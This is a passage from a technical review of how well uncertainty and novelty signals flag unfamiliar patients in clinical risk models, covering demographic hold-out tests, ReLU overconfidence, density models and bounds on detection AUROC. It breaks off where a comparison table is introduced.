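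Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021), in *BEDS-Bench*, ran broader tests. They divided patients in three ways: by sex, into five age bands, and into adults, children and newborns. The children came from an intensive care database at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, and everyone else from MIMIC-III. For each division, they trained models on one group and tested them on new patients from that group and from the others. They tried seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks. Each model used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict one of three outcomes: death in hospital, at least three more days in hospital, or at least seven more.

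They measured prediction AUROC, calibration, and confidence. Prediction AUROC shows whether the model generalizes to the other group. For calibration, they sorted patients into bins by predicted risk and averaged the gaps between each bin's average prediction and the share of its patients who had the outcome, giving larger bins more weight. For confidence, they used the detection AUROC of the prediction's entropy. They also cut the training sets within each division to the same size, so a small training set can't explain a poor result, as it could in the Boston emergency test.

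Leaving out one sex made almost no difference. For deaths, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on men had a prediction AUROC of 0.81 on men and 0.82 on women, and one trained on women had 0.82 on women. Calibration gaps for deaths were also nearly identical for the two sexes. Across all seven models and all three outcomes, the detection AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, whichever sex was left out.

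Ulmer and colleagues count it as a failure of an uncertainty signal when it does not detect women or men left out of training. Avati and colleagues disagree, arguing that if a model predicts equally well for both sexes, expecting it to be less confident about one of them is "undue, and even incorrect". Their argument seems right for sex. In Ulmer and colleagues' eICU experiments, all the models except the Bayes-by-Backprop network had prediction AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.83 on held-out women, only about 0.02 below their results on ordinary patients, even though holding women out removed 45% of the data.

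But prediction AUROC and calibration are averages over all women. A woman in intensive care after a complicated birth is unlike any man in the training data, and there are too few such patients to move either average. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searched for groups of patients on whom clinical risk models were badly calibrated. Most of the groups it found combined three or more traits, such as age, sex and blood pressure. A test that holds out everyone of one sex could easily miss poor calibration in such a group.

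### Ethnicity

Ulmer and colleagues held out Black patients and white patients, and again no signal detected either group in either database. In the Boston cohort, 9.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of Hispanic patients died, compared with 13.2% of patients overall. In a model without extra weight on deaths, accurate predictions for these two groups would therefore tend to have lower entropy, making them harder to detect.

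Azizmalayeri and colleagues did slightly better in eICU. When they trained on white patients, the normalizing flow detected all other patients with an AUROC of 0.61, and PPCA and one nearest-neighbor score reached 0.59. At a threshold where the flow flagged 95% of the other patients, it also flagged 90% of the white patients, close to the 95% expected from guessing.

A newer method, from *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), produced the same result. It uses a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), in which every input passes through its own adjustable curves. Each curve consists of short pieces, and training changes only the pieces near values that occur in the training data. The method compares the trained network with an untrained copy to find the pieces that training left unchanged. A patient whose values fall mostly on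 those pieces is probably unlike the patients in the training data.

Each curve in a KAN takes one input, so a single KAN cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Canevaro and colleagues therefore divide the training patients into clusters and train one KAN per cluster. A patient who fits none of the clusters counts as unfamiliar. The KANs take hidden values from a transformer that predicts death as input, rather than the raw records.

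On the same eICU splits, the KAN method had a detection AUROC of 0.614 ± 0.031 for ethnicity, about the same as the flow, and 0.505 ± 0.005 for age, about the same as guessing. For the ethnicity test, Canevaro and colleagues trained only on white patients. The flow did no better than guessing when it was trained on African American patients instead, so the KAN method needs to be tested that way too.

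### Age

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on patients over 70 and treated all younger adults as unfamiliar. No signal scored above 0.52 in eICU, and the best in MIMIC-IV, the variational autoencoder, scored 0.57. The cut-off makes this test hard because it separates patients whose records may look much the same, such as a 69-year-old and a 71-year-old.

With age bands, Avati and colleagues could check whether uncertainty rises as patients' ages get further from those in the training data. They report results for models trained on patients aged 15 to 50, and the table shows the results for their logistic regression.

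| Age of tested patients | Death: prediction / detection | 3+ more days: prediction / detection | 7+ more days: prediction / detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–50 (familiar) | 0.77 / – | 0.72 / – | 0.70 / – |
| 50–60 | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.50 |
| 60–70 | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.51 |
| 70–80 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.52 |
| Over 80 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.60 |

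AUROC falls steadily with age for all three outcomes, so higher uncertainty for older patients would be an equally useful warning for each. But uncertainty rises only for predictions of death. When the same kind of model predicts a stay of at least three more days, its predictions are less uncertain for people over 80 than for the young patients it trained on. Part of the fall in AUROC may come from older patients being harder to rank, but there is no way to tell how much without results for models trained on people over 80.

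These patients are equally unfamiliar whichever outcome the model predicts, so the most likely explanation for the difference is how common each outcome is. Only 7% of the young patients die, so if the model raises its predicted risk with age, predictions for older patients move toward 50%, where entropy is highest. About 70% of the young patients stay at least three more days, so raising that probability with age moves it toward 100%, where entropy is low. For stays of at least seven more days, the figure is 39%, so many predictions would rise to around 50% or just past it, and entropy would change less. If this is right, the 0.71 for deaths results from how rare death is among the young patients, and it is weak evidence about whether the model responds to unfamiliar patients.

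Avati and colleagues also question using entropy when outcomes are rare. If few patients die, a predicted risk of 50% strongly predicts death, yet its entropy is the highest possible, which would indicate complete uncertainty. They suggest measuring confidence by the distance from the threshold that best separates deaths from survivals. By that measure, the model could be most confident about a group of patients whose predictions are near 50%.

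By contrast, the random forest's detection AUROC for deaths is between 0.77 and 0.78 in all four older bands, so its uncertainty is similar for people in their fifties and people over 80. Decision trees compare age with cut-offs learned in training, and if all of those cut-offs are below 50, the trees treat ages 55 and 85 identically.

Calibration also got worse with age. In predicting deaths, the logistic regression's average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 0.12 in the youngest age group to 0.26 in people over 80.

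### Newborns and children

The warning for newborns was needed because the models, all trained on adults, predicted newborn deaths poorly. Six of Ulmer and colleagues' eight models had an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.38, so they tended to give newborns who died a lower risk than newborns who survived. The anchored ensemble scored 0.47 and the badly fitted Bayes-by-Backprop network 0.52.

A model could get the ranking backwards because normal vital signs differ by age. A resting heart rate of 140 is alarming in an adult but normal in a newborn, while a rate of 80 is normal in an adult but dangerously slow in a newborn. A model that had learned to associate fast heart rates with death would rate a newborn with a heart rate of 140 as sicker than one with a rate of 80.

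But the result may also be partly due to chance. The group has about 3,080 stays, and Avati and colleagues found that only 0.5% of newborns in the same database died. If the rate is similar here, the AUROC depends on about 15 deaths, and a model that ranked newborns at random would usually score between 0.35 and 0.65. The agreement between six models is only weak evidence against chance, since they all ranked the same babies.

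In *BEDS-Bench*, models trained on adults predicted newborn deaths with AUROCs ranging from 0.12 for one type of forest to 0.95 for a Gaussian process. The test set included only about eight deaths, so these figures are imprecise. Still, logistic regression scored 0.94 there but 0.38 in Ulmer and colleagues' study, and different inputs may explain some of the gap. The fixed-length inputs in *BEDS-Bench* mostly record whether a code for a drug, test or diagnosis is present. A newborn who needs many drugs and tests is probably very ill, as an adult would be, so that link may carry over even though the same heart rate means something different in a newborn.

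The reverse test, which used models trained on newborns to predict deaths in adults, included far more deaths. The models ranked adults' risk poorly, with prediction AUROCs from 0.38 to 0.59. In two of them, higher uncertainty distinguished adults from newborns almost perfectly, with detection AUROCs of 0.999 for the Gaussian process and 1.000 for SNGP, a neural network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. The plain neural network had a detection AUROC of 0.000, meaning it was more certain about essentially every adult than about any newborn.

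The calibration figures suggest this happened because the plain network gave nearly every adult a risk close to zero, which is reasonable for newborns, while SNGP predicted risks near 50%. Since 13.3% of the adults died, near-zero predictions would produce an average gap of about 0.133, and the plain network's was 0.127. SNGP's gap was 0.387, roughly what a prediction of 50% for everyone would produce. Both sets of predictions are useless for treating an adult, but SNGP's at least look uncertain.

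Even these two models were unreliable in other tests. When SNGP predicted stays of at least three more days instead of deaths, its detection AUROC for adults fell from 1.000 to 0.36. A Gaussian process trained on the Chinese children gave lower uncertainty for newborns than for the children on all three outcomes.

The most dangerous combination of poor prediction and low uncertainty came from a logistic regression trained on adults and used on the children. Its prediction AUROC for deaths was 0.46, no better than guessing, and its detection AUROC was 0.23, so it was usually more certain about a child than about an adult. The children differed from the adults in country and record system as well as age. Avati and colleagues had to match codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests before they could compare the two databases.

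### What a score near 0.5 can mean

A detection AUROC near 0.5 could mean that the groups are physiologically alike, that they differ in ways the inputs don't record, or that the inputs record the difference but the signal doesn't reflect it. Overlap between groups also limits any signal, as a later section explains.

*Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) reports an average heart rate of 84.8 for 3,560 white patients and 87.3 for 383 Black patients, with a standard deviation of about 16 in both groups. Heart rate therefore gives almost no information about which group a patient belongs to.

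Mean blood pressure differs more, at 77.8 for white patients and 82.2 for Black patients, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the readings are normally distributed, ranking patients from low to high blood pressure would distinguish Black from white patients with an AUROC of about 0.61. A novelty score trained on white patients would have an AUROC of about 0.55, because it measures distance from the white average in either direction and so also gives high scores to white patients with unusually low or high pressure.

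To find out why an uncertainty signal fails, researchers can train a classifier on labeled patients from both groups to predict a patient's group from the same inputs the signal uses. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs contain a difference between the groups that the signal misses. If even a good classifier fails, the inputs probably don't contain a difference, and only other measurements could show whether there is one.

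In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), classifiers trained on group labels identified patients' sex from slides of tissue samples with an average AUROC of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66. Ulmer and colleagues compared intensive care records one feature at a time, which can't replace testing such a classifier on those records.

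The KAN method can still detect a gross error in a single value. Its detection AUROC was 0.90 on eICU records with one feature multiplied by 1,000. This test doesn't show whether the method would miss a small difference spread over many values.

### Leaving a group out and having too few of it

Most hospitals have treated some women and some Black patients, so a demographic group is usually small in the training data rather than missing. Avati and colleagues mention the US Veterans Affairs health system, where the share of women has been rising. The Boston cohort has 2,016 stays by Black patients and 492 by Asian patients, so an ordinary 70% training split would include about 1,400 and 340 of those stays, respectively.

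If a group is missing from the training data, the model can only apply what it learned from other patients. A small group gives the model some examples, but training may favor the majority when the two groups' patterns conflict. A few hundred similar patients in the training data can also be enough to give a new patient a low novelty score, even if they are too few to estimate the group's risk well. A low novelty score is therefore no evidence that the model had enough data on a group.

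In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much a group's share of the training data matters, using chest X-rays, photographs of skin, online comments and handwritten digits. They first trained each model on a random sample of the data, then trained it further on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

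On the chest X-rays, a model detecting fluid around the lungs was equally accurate on old patients whether its further training included only old patients or none. On the skin photographs, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training had left that source out. Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for such differences: that the group was rare in the first round of training, that the model did badly on it to begin with, or that its outcomes were unbalanced. None consistently predicted which groups would benefit from more data.

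What did predict it was how far apart the groups were in the model's hidden values, among cases with the same outcome. Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit. Let ε be the largest difference, for any set of hidden values, between the shares of the two groups that fall in it. If two models use the same hidden values and differ only in the group shares used to train their last layer, then

change in accuracy on the group ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

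If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 0.01, accuracy on the group can change by at most 0.05. This limit is useful only when the groups are very close. For digits above and below five, the measured distance was 0.17, so the limit would allow a change of more than 0.34.

In these experiments, setting a group's share to 0% did not fully exclude it, because the first round of training had included everyone. But Alloula and colleagues also trained models from scratch without a group, and accuracy again fell most for the groups that were furthest apart in the hidden values. Technical differences, such as the angle of an X-ray, usually separated patients more than sex, age and ethnicity did. In two large pretrained X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by angle or procedure raised average accuracy on the groups by about three percentage points.

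*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that a chest X-ray model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were rarer in its training data. But that comparison used one fixed model, so the worse results for older patients could be due to their rarity in the training data or to their X-rays being harder to read. The experiments by Alloula and colleagues are better evidence because they changed the group's share of the training data while keeping the total amount the same.

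Small groups also make the results themselves uncertain. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), models for heart ultrasound did slightly better on women than on men, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparisons by race also had small samples.

If hidden values work the same way in intensive care models, the failure of signals such as Mahalanobis distance on sex and ethnicity is partly reassuring. These signals measure distances between hidden values, so the groups they miss may often be ones a model doesn't need in its training data. Nobody has shown this for intensive care records, and Alloula and colleagues measured accuracy rather than whether the predicted risks were right. They also warn that their groups were coarse. A model that doesn't need a particular balance of white and non-white patients might still need data on one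 of the many populations grouped as "non-white".

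## Why does uncertainty so often fail to rise?

A model's uncertainty can stay low on a held-out group for several reasons. Neural networks make confident predictions beyond their training data, entropy depends on the predicted risk, and novelty scores can be wrong about which records are unusual. Better methods could fix much of this, but they could not distinguish the many held-out patients whose records are just like those of ordinary patients.

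### Confidence far from the training data

Neural networks commonly use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a classifier made of such units becomes almost certain about nearly any record that is extreme enough.

For a given record, each unit is either on or off. As long as the same units stay on, the network reduces to a linear formula, so its logits are Vx + a for some fixed V and a. The network therefore divides all possible records into regions, each with its own formula. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, a record x multiplied by a growing factor α eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region the logits are αVx + a, so the gap between the logits for death and survival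 grows with α, and the probability of one outcome approaches 1. The exception is a region where both outcomes have identical slopes, which Hein and colleagues find hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

In an invented example, the log odds of death are −2 + 0.3x, where x is a patient's heart rate in standard deviations above average. The predicted risk is 12% at x = 0, 73% at x = 10, and within a trillionth of 100% at x = 100. Entropy peaks near x = 7 and then falls, so the prediction looks more certain for an impossible heart rate than for a fairly extreme one. Temperature scaling shrinks the log odds, but the predicted risk still approaches 100% at larger values of x.

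Uncertainty does rise in some classifiers. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance to each training record, gives every outcome nearly the same probability far from the data. With two outcomes, that probability is close to 50%, where a prediction is most uncertain.

### Why averaging several networks is not a cure

Ulmer and Cinà proved a version of the result for a single growing feature and extended it to ensembles and dropout. As the feature grows, each network's prediction settles at a fixed value, so uncertainty measures computed from several predictions settle too. They proved this for maximum probability, variance, predictive entropy and mutual information. Beyond some point, making a record more abnormal no longer changes its measured uncertainty.

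Far from the data, an ensemble's uncertainty depends on whether its networks agree, because each usually predicts a risk near 0 or 1. If five networks all predict a risk near 1, predictive entropy and mutual information are both about zero. If three predict near 1 and two near 0, both measures are about 0.97 bits. But networks trained on the same patients tend to learn similar slopes, so they often agree. Ulmer and colleagues explain that averaging widens the uncertain zone where the networks' decision boundaries differ slightly, but is unlikely to remove the large confident areas beyond it. Anchored ensembles do better on toy data, probably because their networks vary more.

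The proof assumes that every feature affects every logit in the outermost region. In one toy example, about 6% of the plotted points broke this assumption. The proof also doesn't cover categorical features, since their values can't grow without limit.

Another kind of averaging does limit confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights of a network's last layer with a Gaussian distribution that has average μ and covariance Σ. For hidden values h, the log odds are then approximately

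z = μᵀh / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh)

As an already extreme record becomes more extreme, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so z levels off. If the slope of 0.3 in the heart rate example had a standard deviation of 0.3, the predicted risk would level off at about 83%. Assuming the weights are more uncertain lowers that limit but also makes predictions for ordinary patients less confident.

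Ulmer and Cinà suggested other remedies, including networks that output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. But *probly* (2026) found two such "evidential" methods among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Multiplying one feature

In intensive care records, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with 100 features. Larger factors should make the altered patients easier to detect, but for most networks they made detection harder, and the detection AUROC fell far below 0.5. The exceptions were the autoencoder, PPCA, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop. Bayes-by-Backprop also puts a distribution on the weights, so Kristiadi and colleagues' result may explain its success, although Ulmer and colleagues attribute it to a poor fit.

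Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test with three types of network. The table shows detection AUROCs on eICU. A ResNet is a network with shortcut connections between its layers.

| Signal | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, plain network | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Maximum probability, ResNet | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Maximum probability, transformer | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
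| Mahalanobis, plain network | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The energy score on the plain network also fell to 0.14, because the large logits that make a network confident also lower its energy. Mahalanobis distance works on the same network because the corrupted feature pushes the hidden values far from those of any training patient. (A value of zero stays zero whatever the factor, which may be why even the autoencoder levels off at 0.90.)

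Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, used these extreme hidden values to correct the other signals. They proved that if a network's confidence approaches 1 as a feature grows, at least one value in its last hidden layer must grow without limit. Their method sets a threshold 10% above the 99.9th percentile of ordinary patients' hidden values, measures how far a new patient's values exceed it, and adds the result to the existing signal. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar patients, and across five tabular datasets, including eICU and MIMIC-IV, it improved the AUROC of maximum probability on corrupted records by an average of 45.6%.

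Real patients can trigger the same failure. In the earlier benchmark, a plain network trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about eICU patients than about MIMIC-IV patients, with a detection AUROC of only 0.13. When the network was trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV patients, the AUROC was 0.51. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that training on data from many varied hospitals reduces overconfidence.

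### What transformers and tabular foundation models change

On those eICU patients, switching from the plain network to a transformer raised the AUROC of maximum probability from 0.13 to 0.66. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's ability to model how features relate. Another likely reason is that transformers usually rescale their hidden values to a standard size, which stops the logits from growing without limit. The switch only partly fixes the problem, since in a toy example the transformer's confidence still rose in some directions away from the data.

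The ReLU problem explains overconfidence about faulty sensors and some foreign databases, but probably little of the failure on diagnoses and demographic groups. If it caused the failures on held-out groups, transformers should have helped there too. They helped with patients from other care units, but barely with ethnicity in eICU (AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.48) or age (0.46 to 0.48). This pattern makes sense if most held-out patients have ordinary heart rates and temperatures.

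Confidence seems to drop more readily in tabular foundation models. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested them on tables whose rows come from separate entities, such as people or shops. On a table of recorded gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for entities already in its table and 0.51 for new ones, even though the new rows belonged to known classes. Wu and colleagues consider this a fault because they want to accept new entities and reject only unknown classes. For a hospital, the drop is closer to the desired behavior, since a new kind of patient still either dies or survives and there are no unknown classes to reject.

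The gesture table is an extreme case of a more general tendency. Wu and colleagues measured how well a model's maximum probability detects unknown classes. When the known-class rows came from new entities instead of familiar ones, its AUROC fell by 8.5 to 9.2 points for three foundation models, compared with 5.1 for CatBoost, a decision-tree model, and 2.1 for TabM, a neural network. The larger drop means that the foundation models were more likely to treat new entities as unfamiliar.

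Wu and colleagues argue that such a model falls back on its prior when a patient is very different from the examples in its table. The prior is roughly what the model would predict without any similar cases. If a hospital model's prior were the overall death rate of 13%, it would give a very unfamiliar patient a risk of 13%. That prediction has more entropy than the one for a healthy familiar patient, but less than the one for a very sick familiar patient.

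*TabPFN* (2025) warns that TabPFN may perform worse on data that its artificial training datasets represent poorly. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* found that Gaussian processes often gave better uncertainty estimates when data were scarce, though it tested only predictions of continuous quantities. Foundation models also lose accuracy under distribution shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* tested nine of them and reports that prediction AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, although its breakdown includes a few slight improvements. The largest losses came from predicting high blood lead in children whose household poverty level differed from that of the training data.

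### Entropy follows the predicted risk

Entropy is only 0.29 bits at a predicted risk of 5%, compared with 0.56 bits at 13%. A group with mostly low predicted risks therefore has low entropy and looks familiar, even if the training data included no one like them.

Lower risk in the held-out group can push the detection AUROC well below 0.5 even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the model predicts every patient's risk correctly, the typical risk is 13% for ordinary patients and 5% for held-out ones, and the log odds vary around these values with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. The detection AUROC of entropy would then be about 0.32 because of the difference in risk, not because of unfamiliarity. The planned admissions in Boston, with a death rate of 3.4%, are probably an example.

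Measuring disagreement between models helps somewhat. Suppose five models estimate one patient's risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 10%, and another's at 10%, 12%, 13%, 14% and 16%. Predictive entropy is higher for the second patient, even though the estimates for the first differ tenfold. Mutual information correctly ranks the first patient higher, at 0.018 bits versus 0.003.

But the spread in the models' predicted risks also depends on how high the risk is. For a given small difference in log odds, predicted risks differ roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. This is 0.048 at a risk of 5% and 0.113 at 13%, so the models' log odds must differ about 2.4 times as much for a patient at 5% risk to produce the same spread. Researchers could remove this effect by computing the spread in log odds, but differences between tiny risks, such as 0.01% and 0.1%, would then look large.

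Entropy tracks risk more closely when the outcome is rarer, because more predictions lie well below 50%. Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths extra weight, which changes this relationship. The table assumes a death rate of 13%, equal total weight for deaths and survivals, and a model that otherwise predicts perfectly.

| True risk of death | Entropy without weights | Entropy with balanced weights |
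|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 13% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without weights, the patient with a 40% risk looks the most uncertain, but adding weights makes that patient look more certain than the one with a 5% risk. Developers who add weights to catch more deaths also change which patient groups look uncertain, probably without intending to. Avati and colleagues' results for older patients suggest that the choice of outcome has a similar effect.

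Novelty scores avoid this problem because they ignore the predicted risk. But *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the predicted probability is what directly affects a decision. A patient can be unlike those in the training data and still have a well-founded prediction of low risk. Novelty scores also failed on most diagnoses and demographic groups, so the link between entropy and risk can't be the whole explanation.

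### When novelty scores call unfamiliar patients typical

Many novelty scores come from density models, which estimate how common each kind of record is. Hein and colleagues noted reports that such models can assign high densities to images unlike those they were trained on. Normalizing flows are the best-known case. A common explanation is that they mostly learn relationships between neighboring pixels, which are similar in most photographs. Hospital tables have no neighboring pixels, so flows may have less of this problem with them. The flow's excellent results in Amsterdam fit this view, and so does its detection AUROC of 1.00 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it on eICU and tested it on MIMIC-IV.

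Density models can also fail, on tables as well as images, when held-out patients vary less than ordinary patients. These models give low novelty scores to records near the center of the training data, so the held-out group can look more typical than the ordinary patients. Suppose that 14 independent features have the same averages in both groups, but their standard deviations are 10% lower among held-out patients. A score based on squared distance from the average would have a detection AUROC of about 0.35. With 588 independent features, it would be below 0.01. Real features overlap heavily, so the effect of 588 real features would be weaker.

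This is a poor explanation for the flow's score of 0.32 on patients from other Boston care units, because the cardiovascular patients it trained on were probably the more uniform group. Another possible explanation is that the flow had too little training data. With one feature multiplied by 10, its AUROC was 0.70 on eICU, which had 54,826 patients, but only 0.54 on MIMIC-IV, which had 18,180. With the feature multiplied by 1,000, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.76. In the care unit test, the flow trained on only part of MIMIC-IV. Nobody has tested whether the amount of data explains the low score, but retraining the flow on eICU samples of different sizes would do so.

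A model designed for mixed data isn't necessarily better. HI-VAE, one such model, had an AUROC of 0.50 on eICU even when a feature was 1,000 times too large, while the ordinary variational autoencoder reached 0.90. Such failures look fixable, since other density models handled the same records well.

### Overlap sets a ceiling

Even a perfect method could not separate held-out patients from ordinary patients whose records look the same. The total variation distance T measures how much the two groups' records differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible records, between the share of held-out patients whose records fall in the set and the share of ordinary patients whose records do. T is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap.

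Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, explain how T limits the detection AUROC, using a result they credit to Sadasivan and colleagues. Their subject is telling human from machine writing, but the mathematics is the same. Choose any threshold, and let u be the share of ordinary patients it flags. By the definition of T, it can flag at most u + T of the held-out patients, and it can never flag more than all of them. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the second share against the first, so

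AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−T) (u + T) du + T = ½ + T − T²/2

If T is 0.2, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If T is 0.1, the limit is about 0.60. These limits apply to every signal computed from the record, because no calculation can add information that the record lacks.

Groups can differ significantly even when the ceiling is low. Suppose one feature's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher among 2,000 held-out patients than among 12,000 others. The standard error of the difference is √(1/2,000 + 1/12,000) = 0.024 standard deviations, so the difference is 4.1 standard errors, and p is about 0.00003. If the feature is normally distributed, T is about 0.04, which puts the ceiling on detection AUROC at only 0.54. Ranking patients by the feature, which is the best possible signal in this example, gives 0.53. That is slightly below the ceiling, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe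 the ceiling as attainable for any two distributions.

A novelty score can miss many small differences that would together help separate new patients from the training patients. If 14 independent measurements each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, a classifier that used the direction of every shift would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.60. A hospital can't build that classifier in advance because it can't know how its next group of unfamiliar patients will differ. A novelty score doesn't use the directions. If it used squared distance from the average patient, the average score would rise only from 14 to 14.14, while individual scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 5.3, so its AUROC would be about 0.51.

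Rearranging the formula gives the smallest T that is compatible with an observed AUROC:

T ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

The variational autoencoder's AUROC of 0.80 on the care unit test implies a T of at least 0.37, so overlap can't be why the flow failed on the same patients. For sex in eICU, the best AUROC was 0.55, which implies a T of at least about 0.05. This low bound is consistent with heavy overlap but doesn't prove it, because a better signal might exist.

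Pooling patients can reveal differences that are undetectable in one person. In the single-feature example, comparing the average of 400 held-out patients with the average of 400 ordinary ones would raise the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.92. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of cases needed grows with 1/T², so halving T requires about four times as many. Pooling can show that a batch of patients differs, but not which patients are unfamiliar. To raise the maximum AUROC for single patients, a hospital would have to add measurements that distinguish the groups, such as creatinine for kidney failure.

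## When should an unfamiliar patient trigger a warning?

Even if a signal could detect every unfamiliar patient, a hospital would still have to decide which of them need a warning. One view is that software should flag every patient from outside the training population, because nobody knows how well the model predicts for them. Another is that it should flag only likely errors, which would exclude unfamiliar groups for whom the model predicts well. The table sorts some of the Boston results by both criteria.

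| | Model predicts well | Model predicts badly |
|---|---|---|
| Signal detects the group | Planned admissions (weakly, by a variational autoencoder) | Newborns |
| Signal misses the group | Women; thyroid disorders | Emergency admissions, in the more pessimistic of two studies |

Whether the signal should flag every unfamiliar patient or only those the model predicts badly for, it worked for newborns and failed for emergency admissions. The two standards give different results for groups the model predicts well for. The signal flagged planned admissions, which is a success if every unfamiliar patient should be flagged and a false alarm if only errors matter. It did not flag women, which is a failure only under the standard that every unfamiliar patient should be flagged.

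The best argument for flagging every unfamiliar patient is that a hospital can't know which column of the table a new group belongs in. Researchers can fill in the table because they already have outcomes for the patients they held out. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that a model's performance isn't guaranteed on patients unlike its training data, and they want software to detect such patients before the model makes a prediction. Waiting for outcomes is slow. If 13% of a new group die and the model's true prediction AUROC is about 0.8, a hospital needs roughly 230 patients, including 30 who die, to measure that AUROC to within 0.1.

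The best argument for warning only when a prediction is likely to be wrong is that every patient is unfamiliar in some respect. A patient may be the first in the data to take a new drug, yet the prediction may be no less accurate. Warnings about such patients distract staff and lead them to ignore the warnings that matter.

The disagreement comes down to whether anyone can predict errors for a group without having outcomes from that group.

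### Scoring detectors by lost performance

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, count a scan as abnormal only if it noticeably affects how well a model performs. They used networks that outline tumors: lung nodules on CT scans, and vestibular schwannomas, which grow near the inner ear, on MRI scans. Each outline gets a score *S* from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the correct one. They set a detector's threshold so that 95% of ordinary scans pass, and then compute

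expected performance drop = average over unfamiliar scans of (S₀ − S) × A

where S₀ is the average score on ordinary scans, and A is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it rejects it. Lower is better.

Suppose S₀ is 0.80 and four unfamiliar scans score 0.80, 0.78, 0.40 and 0.10. Two detectors that each reject half of these scans can differ greatly in how much harm they prevent. If rejected scans count as no drop, a detector that rejects the first two leaves an average drop from S₀ of (0.40 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.275, while one that rejects the last two leaves an average drop of 0.005.

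The two ways of scoring can rank real detectors very differently. These are averages over six kinds of unfamiliar MRI scan:

| Detector | Detection AUROC | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness histogram | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| None (accept every scan) | – | 0.05 |

Entropy is worse than guessing at separating unfamiliar scans from ordinary ones, but it leaves the smallest performance drop because it mostly accepts scans that the network outlines well. Generalized ODIN detects unfamiliar scans well, but the drop is slightly larger with it than with no detector, perhaps because it changes the network itself. On CT scans, every detector reduced the drop, from 0.38 to between 0.15 and 0.29. Vasiliuk and colleagues also trained a CT network on artificially distorted scans. It made the fewest false tumor detections when it rejected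 no scans, so making a model more robust can work better than adding a warning.

Researchers could score held-out group tests in the same way, but predictions of death need more care. A score for a single scan is meaningful, whereas a single patient given a 13% risk either dies or doesn't. Researchers could use the squared difference between the risk and the outcome, but even a model that predicted every risk exactly would have an average squared error of 0.113 for patients at 13% risk and 0.24 for patients at 40%. Performance would therefore appear to drop in a sicker group even if the model made no mistakes. A fairer approach is to compare the model's error with that of a second model, tested on the same patients but trained on data that included other members of the group.

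In *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) tried to identify likely errors before the outcomes are available. They flag a patient who fails either of two checks. The density check requires a high enough share of the patient's features to fall within the training data's borders. The local fit check requires the model to have been accurate for the most similar patients with known outcomes.

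Researchers trained a random forest on men from MIMIC-III and tested it on 2,273 women and 893 other men. The table compares their two checks for unfamiliar patients with flagging patients based on the forest's own uncertainty.

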